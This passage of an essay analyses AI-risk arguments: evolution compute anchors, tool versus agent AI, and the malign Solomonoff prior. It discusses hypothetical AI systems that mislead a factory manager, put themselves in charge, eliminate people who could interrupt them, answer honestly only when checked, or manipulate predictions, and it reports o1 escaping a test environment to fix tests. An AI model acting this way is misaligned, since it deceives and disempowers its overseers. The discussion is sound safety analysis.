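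Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any one time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. That comes to roughly 10^4 FLOP per second each. She took the period to be about 10^16 seconds, on the order of a billion years:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, compares this with the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Google used to train its language model PaLM, announced in 2022. The difference is about 17 orders of magnitude. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. If that growth could last, closing the gap would take about thirty years from PaLM. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast.

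Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate. They put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10^25 and estimated that simulating a billion years of their activity in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Over a year, that comes to roughly 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's figure.

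Both estimates leave out the computation an engineer could save. Much of natural selection went into matters such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that a person would see how to improve. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and knew of no good way to narrow that down.

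The estimates also leave out the computing power needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Natural selection worked in a physical world that already existed, just as Layzell's circuits used radio waves that were already there. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection, and a commenter there replies that repeating evolution might need only fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

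Suppose the amplifier firm's computer performs a trillion operations a second. In a ten-hour night it performs about 4 × 10^16 operations, or 4 × 10^19 after a thousandfold upgrade. Cotra's figure is more than 21 orders of magnitude higher, so the upgrade is very unlikely to let the firm repeat evolution by brute force, even if its search space contained a general system. This doesn't establish a safe amount of compute for other searches, because the reductions in compute at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would be larger than that difference.

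### One success, seen by its own products

These totals cover only one successful run. If most such runs fail, anyone who wanted a reliable result would need enough resources for the failures too. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves through a smooth series of small improvements on most planets with life. In the other, it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, people who ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not be there to ask. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In the terms of the toy search, human existence shows that *p* is above zero for natural selection but doesn't by itself show how far above.

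Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everybody who exists. Everybody is in those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails.

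The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for worlds with more people. This favours tails by a factor of a hundred, so heads and tails are equally likely once you learn your room number. When applied to evolution, the assumption overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers. Some people find it hard to accept such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that humans evolved is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so anyone who uses it has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

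One such detail is that considerable intelligence evolved several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human observers would exist whether or not crows were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain why intelligence evolved repeatedly. However, all these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and may have taken extraordinary luck. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought.

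Timing provides more evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use a comparison from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In those cases, the hard locks all take about equally long, even one that would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is, on average, about as long as each hard lock took. The Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests only a few extremely improbable steps. With seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The same model implies that at most one such step happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

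The evidence therefore counts against the idea that clever brains evolved from simple ones only through extreme luck, and it is much weaker evidence about the steps before brains. A search that starts from something with the useful features of a nervous system might have a realistic path to general intelligence, but evolutionary history gives no reason to think that a search starting from amplifier layouts has one.

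### Whether training resembles evolution

Most AI developers train their systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments in whatever direction improves the score, rather than by evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this difference makes human evolution useless for predicting AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead in many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

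In Pope's account, natural selection adjusted genes, the genes built a brain, and the brain did the learning. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the genes. In most animals, death then wiped out everything the brain had learned. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which suddenly allowed some of that learning to survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

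Gradient descent adjusts the learned system directly, and nobody deletes a network's knowledge after each adjustment. Pope writes that to repeat the human case, developers would have to create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that shaped it, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this an absurd way to build anything. One real two-level method put between 10 and 40 times as much compute into its inner level as into its outer level, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner-level compute. Pope still accepts that progress could become very fast in other ways, for instance if AIs do AI research.

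Pope also disputes the example of contraception. Each person's brain learns from birth in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people resemble two networks trained on different data, rather than one network moved to a new setting. If so, the example shows little about how a trained network behaves when its circumstances change.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a past event can still be evidence even when we understand why it happened. If people could cite a past case only when its exact mechanism applied to AI, they would have to give up most arguments from history. This seems right, but a case is weaker evidence when its mechanism does not carry over to AI, and the reply does not show how much weaker.

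The biology is also open to dispute. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, so the ability to pass on learning may not explain why only humans built a civilisation. Perhaps culture was a second search that kept and combined good ideas, and found things such as fire and language that genetic evolution had missed. Nobody knows enough about what happened to rule out something similar with AI.

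Other critics accept the analogy and draw the opposite lesson from it. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, evolution selected for particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it selected for them. If the analogy holds, AIs should mostly do what their training selected for. People still have the drives that selection gave them, but those drives spread because they led to children, and contraception now lets people satisfy them without having children.

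*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure, since it greatly increased the number of humans. It adds that if intelligent species usually turned against their genes, we should find the ruins of earlier ones that died out. The population growth is a fair point, and it makes contraception look like a small loss so far. The lack of ruins is weaker evidence, because we would also find none if no earlier species had reached that stage. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist expects people to abandon DNA altogether if a better format for minds comes along. The optimist replies that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for.

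Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises them for relying so heavily on it and says their arguments are not rooted in evidence. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeders choose what to select for, look at each generation and change course if they dislike the result. They have produced dependable sheepdogs this way, but also flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for the face and paid too little attention to the airway.

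## The tool that only answers questions: a thought experiment about powerful search

A driver who asks a map service for directions gets a route and then decides whether to follow it. Some people have proposed that even a very capable AI could work this way, leaving humans to carry out or reject its plans. Bostrom replied that a powerful enough search could go wrong even if nobody had designed it to act.

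### Karnofsky's map service

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of part of that critique, objects that the institute assumed any general AI would be an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. Karnofsky's counter-example was Google Maps, which compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking a user into taking a particular route.

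Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the second step, and he thought they could do this in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each.

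Such a tool could still misunderstand a question and rank a poor answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately. He also rejected the idea that a good tool would have to collect data itself, because it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this description hides the difficult parts. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't do that. On hard problems, a planner returns whatever good answer it can easily reach with its methods. People needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A tool that did better than people on problems like that would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much less like a map service.

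Explaining an answer is hard too. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible games. Builders might therefore add people's understanding of an answer, or their reactions to it, to the score. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. He believes it and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

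Whether a tool would mislead people depends on what it scores. Consider the earlier planning system, which has to cut a factory's power bill. One plan saves 20 per cent, and the manager has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Another saves 40 per cent by switching off the ventilation. The manager has a 5 per cent chance of accepting this plan if it is described honestly, and an 80 per cent chance if the description leaves out the ventilation.

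If the system scores each plan by what it would save once carried out, the ventilation plan wins, and misleading wording doesn't raise its score. If it scores each message by the saving it expects after the manager has read it, the first plan gets 18 points, the honest version of the second gets 2 and the misleading version gets 32. With more compute, the system would then find even more persuasive messages. Karnofsky's tool scores plans, so it avoids this problem as long as its builders keep to that design, but it still ranks the ventilation plan first.

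### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom took up the proposal in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended. It doesn't threaten humanity, but only because it is too weak.
2. When nobody knows how to program a solution, the programmer writes a formal test of success and leaves a search to find something that passes.
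3. A more powerful and more general search reaches solutions that a weaker one would miss, including some that the programmer never imagined.
4. Trouble can start in the solution, which may pass the test in a way nobody intended. The result can be just as bad if a person carries it out.
5. Trouble can also start in the search. A sophisticated search plans its own work, including where to look first, which data to gather and how to use its computers. Its plan might begin with getting more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it, and the software might act on this plan before it has answered the question.
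6. A system built as a tool may therefore come to behave like an agent. It may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where people can inspect them.

Compute matters at step 3, but Bostrom didn't think it was enough, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with their length. If each step of a plan offers ten options, there are 10^20 plans of twenty steps, and a search with a thousand times the compute can look only three steps further ahead. A method that narrowed the ten options to two at each step could search 66 steps ahead with the original compute. In a note, Bostrom wrote that known algorithms could probably produce superintelligence if they had enough computing power, but that another century of Moore's law would not supply it. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^15 in a century, which would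 extend the ten-option search by only fifteen steps.

The argument therefore supports the claim about generality only if extra compute also makes the search cleverer. Developers can achieve this by using the compute to train a network to pick out promising options, but not by running the same simple search for longer.

Bostrom's evidence is also stronger for step 4 than for step 5. He described several evolved circuits that passed their tests in ways nobody expected, including Bird and Layzell's accidental radio, but he had no example of a search taking steps to get more hardware. He thought a machine would probably need to understand the world about as well as an ordinary adult even to conceive of a plan for taking it over. It would also need some way to act, which the amplifier program lacks if it can only choose what to simulate next.

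Step 4 is less worrying when people can check the answer. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple mechanical procedure can check it and would catch a bad proof however much compute the theorem prover had. Somebody could still have stated the wrong theorem, which the procedure wouldn't detect. Where checking takes a lot of work, Bostrom suggested testing a random sample of answers, but he warned that a deceptive system might answer honestly only when it expected that people could check.

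If specialised tools could do all the work people want from AI, nobody would need to build the general kind that worried Bostrom. He thought it infeasible to build tools for every task, because the economy contains too many and some would change before anyone finished the software for them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent, and proposed that a comprehensive set of AI services could amount to general intelligence. If he is right, developers could give each service more compute without building one planner that understands everything.

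### Plans that include the planner

A planner needs to know which resources it can use, such as money, staff and equipment. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out that the AI is one of those resources. He argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without saying so openly, for example by copying the software into another system, or by leading people to consult the tool so often that they end up following it in everything. *Tools versus agents* similarly observes that any plan works more efficiently if the AI oversees it, so even an AI with no preferences would rate plans more highly if they included its oversight.

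Armstrong added that the plan gets better as the AI gets smarter, so more compute could improve it. Suppose that new motors would cut the factory's bill by 10 per cent. Letting the planner run every machine, minute by minute, would save 5 per cent with the present planner and 15 per cent with a better one. The present planner therefore recommends the motors, but after an upgrade it recommends putting itself in charge, although nobody has changed its objective. The manager can still refuse, but may see no reason to.

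Readers objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that an order to suggest a plan and stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. He acknowledged that he could show his result only in a toy case, and that the real question was how far it applied beyond that. The result requires at least a search space that includes plans about software. Google Maps chooses among routes, and no route turns Google Maps into an agent, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to it, however much computing power it has.

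Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents anyway because they work better. One reason is speed. Suppose a calculation takes 99 minutes and a person then spends one minute reviewing the result. The review takes 1 per cent of the total time. With a thousand times the compute, the calculation takes about six seconds and the review takes 91 per cent of the total, so the owner of a faster machine gains more by removing the person.

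Reviewers may also become less useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Much other software never had a human reviewer. Yudkowsky noted, for example, that a car changes its fuel mixture without the driver's permission.

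Branwen's other reason is that agents can learn more efficiently, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. He offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to find out when acting is useless. It also compares the best possible systems on performance alone, so it doesn't show that the agent a company actually trains will perform better than its tool or be as safe.

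This partly supports Bostrom's step 5, because a system that manages its own search often gets better results. But many of the choices Branwen lists are harmless, such as a network focusing its processing on the unclear part of a picture. Others expect tools and agents to specialise, and expect most of the intelligence to come from large models that learn to predict fixed data.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI companies are trying to make their systems more like agents because customers want agents. It also claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. However, o1 was a general language model rather than a specialised one. Competition can explain why people replace tools with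 agents, but companies build those agents on purpose, so they are not accidental products of search.

### A passive model that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay published under the name Veedrac, tells a story about a language model that seems too limited to be dangerous. It has no goals, no memory from one question to the next and no information about which computer it is running on. Each time it runs, it can do about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. Its developer knows the arguments about AI risk and believes these limits address them.

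The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model returns a few lines of code. The code prompts the model for a list of ideas, then prompts it again, in a separate run for each idea, for a program that would carry the idea out. The code runs each program as it arrives.

The model can write this code without a hidden motive, using only the facts that language models can produce ideas and simple programs, and that trying many ideas is likely to get more paperclips than trying one. But the code is a crude agent, because it has a goal, looks for ways to reach it and acts on them. The developer reads it and decides not to run it.

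Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed many unwanted orders. In the worst case, one run of the model outputs a fix for the poor coordination between the programs. Later runs rewrite the parent program, copy it to other machines on the network and store their results in a shared database. One branch becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. A system made of many runs of the model has begun to improve itself, even though the model is no cleverer than before.

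In this story, the compute that matters is what the system uses after the model has answered. If every call produced ten ideas, and the program for each idea made another such call, the sixth level would contain a million calls. A fixed compute budget would end the process early.

The opening is easy to believe, since programmers routinely ask language models for code and run it. The rest requires a long series of repairs to succeed, and Veedrac has no experiment to show that they would. The code in the essay would not work as printed. The model guessed the command for calling itself, and a misspelt variable would leave a blank in the second request where the idea should be. In a comment under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a reader complained that Veedrac had started from an intuition and made it look like an argument. The reader also called it clearly false that agency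 is independent of optimisation power.

The model in the story is also far from specialised, since it can write in any programming language and draw on every widely known fact. A program specialised in amplifier design could only have returned a circuit.

### Objections, and the searches they cover

A constraint solver finds values that satisfy a set of rules, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Anyone who knows the rules can pause it halfway and predict its exact next step, even without knowing what the final timetable will be. Some of Bostrom's readers therefore doubt that an agent could emerge unnoticed inside such a search. Their objection is a good answer to step 5 for searches that follow fixed rules, because more compute only adds more steps of the same kind.

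The objection doesn't answer step 4. The finished timetable may give a teacher seven classes in a row because nobody wrote a rule about breaks. If the candidates are computer programs, an engineer might be able to predict which program the search will test next but have no idea what that program will do when it runs. The objection also fails when a large neural network guides the search, because an engineer who pauses the network will find a mass of numbers that nobody fully knows how to interpret.

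Defenders of tool AI also stress that a tool does nothing until someone asks it a question. This protects people well when searches are short and somebody reads the results before using them. It offers less protection if a single question sets off weeks of work on thousands of machines, because everything in step 5 could happen before the answer arrives. A passive tool can also affect the world if people follow its answers automatically. Branwen points out that Google Maps alters traffic by advising so many drivers, and that giving each driver the quickest route can make the roads slower for everyone.

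Another objection to Bostrom's argument is that the danger comes from adaptive planning, which means finding another way when something blocks the first. If a goal is any state of the world that a process tends to bring about, then a bomb has a goal, and Google Maps has the goal of displaying short routes. But a bomb with a broken fuse doesn't find another way to explode. The objection applies to searches that can only change their candidates, such as the amplifier program or a program that uses extra compute to find more decimal places of the square root of two, but not to a planner that can predict what people will do and choose its actions accordingly.

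A system without adaptive planning can still do harm. A bomb can kill people without planning anything, and the network that stopped its car on the slip road lengthened the average commute without any plan for dealing with people who objected. But a faulty system that cannot plan around people will not try to stop them from switching it off.

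## A predictor with unlimited compute: the argument that its hypotheses contain agents

A predictor does even less than a tool that proposes plans. It reads the start of a sequence, such as a string of temperature readings, and gives a probability for each possible continuation. An ideal predictor follows a fixed rule and has no goal. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that agents might still steer its predictions, because the predictor treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its data, and some of those programs may contain agents.

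### Solomonoff induction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal rule in the 1960s. To predict the next digit, it takes every program whose output begins with the digits seen so far and lets each one vote, with short programs counting for more than long ones. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a sequence *x* is then

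*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

and the probability that the next digit is 1 is *M*(*x*1) / (*M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1)). Researchers call these weights the Solomonoff prior or universal prior, a prior being the probabilities one starts with before seeing any data.

Suppose the digits so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s for ever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the shorter program counts eight times as much, and the probability that the next digit is 0 is 8/9, or about 89 per cent. If a 0 comes next, the predictor discards the longer program.

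The rule learns well. If a 1,000-bit program generates the whole sequence, the predictor gives that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). Each time the predictor gives the correct next digit only an even chance, the sequence's probability halves, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

Nobody can build such a predictor. It would have to run infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them would run for ever without printing another digit. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, although the difference between any two general-purpose languages is at most the length of a translator. Solomonoff's rule is still useful as a picture of what a search with unlimited compute would do. The predictor's task is narrow, but its search space contains every program, including every general AI that could run on a computer. The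 argument therefore depends on whether a program containing a general AI would outscore the rest.

### How agents could get into the predictions

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument using the example of a predictor that has to guess what a person will type next. A program could do this by simulating the person and the room, or by simulating the whole universe from its beginning and reporting what that person types. Simulating everything may take less code, because the universe probably started in a simpler state than any particular room is in now. It would take vastly longer to run, but Solomonoff's rule depends only on the program's length. A program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have built a simulation of ours, and report what the person types in that simulation. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours,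 this program might be the shortest of all.

Xu compares the detour to a made-up programming language in which people must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. If the language has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, the shortest way to write almost any program is to quote the ordinary version and run it. Any safety feature of the outer language is then useless, because the quoted code does the computation.

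Xu uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how short a program for a universe with agents could be. The game is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written it in 6 bytes in one language (a byte is 8 bits). Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often. His total is about 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, since he based it on patterns that only grow or copy themselves.

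Suppose agents evolve in such a universe and come to control most of it. They study their physics, find that it is very simple, and realise that their universe is among the shorter programs that a Solomonoff predictor elsewhere would consider. They can therefore affect its predictions by writing in the right place. They work out which places a short program would most likely read, such as the cells that were alive at the start, and write there an accurate copy of the data that some important predictor is receiving. The program for their universe keeps fitting the data, so it keeps its weight while others drop out. Then, just before people act on a prediction, the agents write whatever will get those people to do what the agents want, such as run software that the agents designed.

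The agents can also concentrate their efforts by ignoring predictors that use a language in which the agents' universe takes a lot of code to describe. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They can also ignore all but the one decision in a thousand that matters. Together, these choices multiply their influence in the remaining cases by between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

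Whether that is enough depends on the length of the best program without agents. If that program is 1,000 bits long, a 990-bit program with agents gets about a thousand times as much weight, and the agents control the prediction almost completely. If the program with agents is 1,010 bits long, they control about 0.1% of the prediction. The argument therefore depends on small differences in length between programs that nobody has written.

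### Whether the agents could manage it

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later misleads people needs no extra code for the switch, which might otherwise make it longer than one that just predicts well. The program contains only some laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, and the agents' decision to mislead people follows from these. He also considers whether agents from different universes would cancel each other out. Since every extra bit halves a program's weight, he thinks one especially simple universe might outweigh all the others whose agents care about the same decision.

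The agents would still have to guess where to write. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* points out that they can observe their universe but not the rule that reports on it. In a small machine with 80 reporting instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possible rules, or about 10^38. The agents' observations fit all of them equally well, so greater intelligence would not improve their guess.

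Christiano answered that the ordinary program has the same difficulty. Few reporting rules would pick out the pixels of one camera on Earth, so a program that predicts the camera must use many bits to specify where it is. The agents could write in many places at once, for example by running physics experiments at record energies or arranging matter in clumps the size of stars, and they could ignore places they couldn't control. Even if a civilisation had only a 1 per cent chance of trying this, that would add only about 7 bits to the length of its program. Christiano accepted that the camera has an advantage because it appears earlier in history, when less is going on. He was right that only the relative length of the programs matters, but neither he nor his critic could count the rules.

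The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in 2024. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, and agents inside a program can only do computable things. They can't run the predictor to see what it would do, and no universe they can simulate contains anyone running it. So they can't reason about the predictor, even though they can influence it. They could reason about computable substitutes instead, but a substitute that works in practice has to favour programs that finish quickly. A program that simulates a universe until agents evolve is extremely slow, so the agents can't influence such a substitute.

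Other people replied that you can influence a process without being able to simulate it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which advisers the officials will trust, and exploit this, without simulating the officials or the other nine. Nostalgebraist doubted that rough guesses would be good enough for the agents, because they are reasoning about a predictor whose programs include the agents themselves, and small errors might grow at each level of this reasoning. A chess program has a similar regress, since its best move depends on the opponent's reply, which depends on the program's next move, and so on, yet it plays well even with crude assumptions about the later moves. It is still unclear whether crude assumptions would also be enough for the agents.

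### Changed minds and a simpler version

Cole Wyeth, who had argued against Christiano, explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why he now takes the argument more seriously. He used to think that an ideal predictor's beliefs ought to track reality, so that if it gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too, and nobody was manipulating anyone.

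Anyone who makes a prediction knows that the prediction comes from something inside the universe, such as a brain or a computer. Conversations at a conference convinced him that Solomonoff's rule leaves this knowledge out. Under the rule, the data could just as well come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust, so an ordinary explanation has to use some of its bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that thinks. If the inhabitants of another universe simulate only important decision-makers, an explanation that places the predictor in one of their simulations needs almost no extra bits to specify this.

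Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and provide enough computing power for a great many simulations. Its inhabitants have to care a lot about universes they can never visit. The threat also fades, though perhaps over many years, because every important moment that passes without interference is evidence that nobody is waiting to interfere. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Charlie Steiner had already made a similar judgement in a 2022 post titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal". LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists both posts.

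The simplest reason to agree with Steiner's title is that nobody can run the predictor. Xu adds that if every civilisation expects manipulation and refuses to rely on such predictors, the agents gain nothing by manipulating the predictors. But a reviewer of Xu's essay thought the danger would apply to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can work out what other civilisations would probably do, none of which requires unlimited compute.

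David Matolcsi's version, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), doesn't need Solomonoff's rule either. He imagines that people have built an extremely capable AI that answers questions honestly. An alien civilisation is demanding some of their territory, and they ask the AI which decision their president is more likely to approve of ten years later, fighting or giving in. By any normal calculation, they would win the war and be glad they had fought it.

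The AI reasons that such decisive moments are rare, while an advanced civilisation could easily simulate millions of AIs in exactly this position. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, run by somebody who wants to influence real AIs like itself. It estimates that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours, so they would show it a president who approves if it recommends giving in and is disappointed if it recommends war. The AI therefore honestly predicts that giving in will win approval, and the people hand over their territory.

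Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for a probability, when people needed an answer that weighted each possibility by how much was at stake. Even a predictor that is accurate and reports its estimates truthfully can mislead people who forget the stakes. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated AIs for every real one, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The simulations then account for 99.9 per cent of the probability, but the real case should count for a thousand times as much in the decision as all the simulations combined.

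The AI in Matolcsi's story has to reason about the values of civilisations it has never observed, so it is already a general system. The story describes how such a system could go wrong, but gives no reason to expect a narrow predictor to become general. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

### What survives with finite compute

A real predictor can use only programs that it has time to run. The simplest finite version of Solomonoff's rule tries every program up to *N* bits long and stops each one after *T* steps. This takes about 2^(*N*+1) × *T* steps. With 10^41 operations, Cotra's estimate for the evolution of nervous systems, it could try every program of up to about 95 bits for a trillion steps each. A 95-bit program is about 12 bytes long, shorter than the 16 bytes Xu guessed for a universe with agents, and a trillion steps is a tiny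 fraction of what evolution used. With a thousand times as much compute, the predictor could try programs only about ten bits longer for the same number of steps.

Agents can influence this predictor only if their whole universe runs within the compute limit for a single program, which is a tiny share of the compute the search uses. This rules out Christiano's evolved civilisations. It also rules out full simulations of our own universe, so the predictor has to rely on fast approximations, as most sciences do.

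One of these approximations could still be an agent. A search through a huge number of programs might find a compact one that is itself a good general predictor, perhaps more efficient than the search that found it. That program would be a learned optimiser, and it might have aims of its own. It couldn't be more efficient than a search that already made the best possible use of its compute, but people rarely build methods that efficient.

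Readers of Wyeth's essay disagreed about whether mathematics rules this out. One pointed out that the finite predictor keeps a version of the original guarantee. If some program within the limits predicts the data well, the predictor's total extra error is at most about that program's length in bits. Another reader objected that an agent could predict perfectly for as long as it liked, then make its one false prediction when that would most advance its own goals. The objection seems right, because the guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors come or how much harm each one does.

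The speed prior, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, penalises slow programs without setting a fixed limit. As Xu describes it, the logarithm of a program's running time counts as extra length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for *t* steps therefore has the weight

2^(−(ℓ + log₂ *t*)) = 2^(−ℓ) / *t*

Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Suppose a 500-bit program evolves a civilisation over 10^60 steps, while a 600-bit program makes its predictions directly in a million steps. Solomonoff's rule gives the program with the civilisation 2^100 times the weight of the direct one. Under the speed prior, their effective lengths are about 699 and 620 bits, so the direct program gets 2^79 times the weight of the other.

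The penalty is logarithmic, so even 10^300 steps, far more than any computer could ever perform, add only about 1,000 bits. If the direct program in the example were 1,000 bits long, the program containing the civilisation would easily outrank it. The speed prior therefore removes slow programs that contain agents only where a fast competing program of roughly similar length exists. A fixed limit on computation removes every program that exceeds it, and every real computer has such a limit.

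Even a very fast program might contain an agent. One way to study this is with circuits, where each gate performs one small operation, so the number of gates measures both the length of the description and the amount of computation. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post "Are minimal circuits deceptive?" is about whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive, meaning that it does the task well only because this serves some other goal. The hopeful answer is no, because deciding whether to cooperate takes gates, and a circuit without those gates would be smaller and do the task equally well.

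Xu summarises Hubinger's argument against relying on a penalty on running time to rule out agents. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it, and a quick search may find a wasteful network. Suppose a search of 100 steps finds a network that needs 50 steps to answer, while finding one that needs only 20 takes 10,000 steps. The quick search gives the faster program, with 150 steps in total instead of 10,020. Its network wastes 30 steps, which could go into pursuing a goal nobody chose, and a search thorough enough to remove the waste would make the whole program slower. The penalty therefore can't guarantee that there are no agents, although this argument gives no reason to expect one in any particular search.

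Practical searches also don't try programs in order of length. Training a network can reach programs far longer than 95 bits, and Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the kinds of solution that training favours. The argument doesn't apply to a predictor that chooses only among simple formulas, such as ones relating temperature to current, because none of them contains an agent.

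## Game-playing networks that learned to plan and stayed specialised

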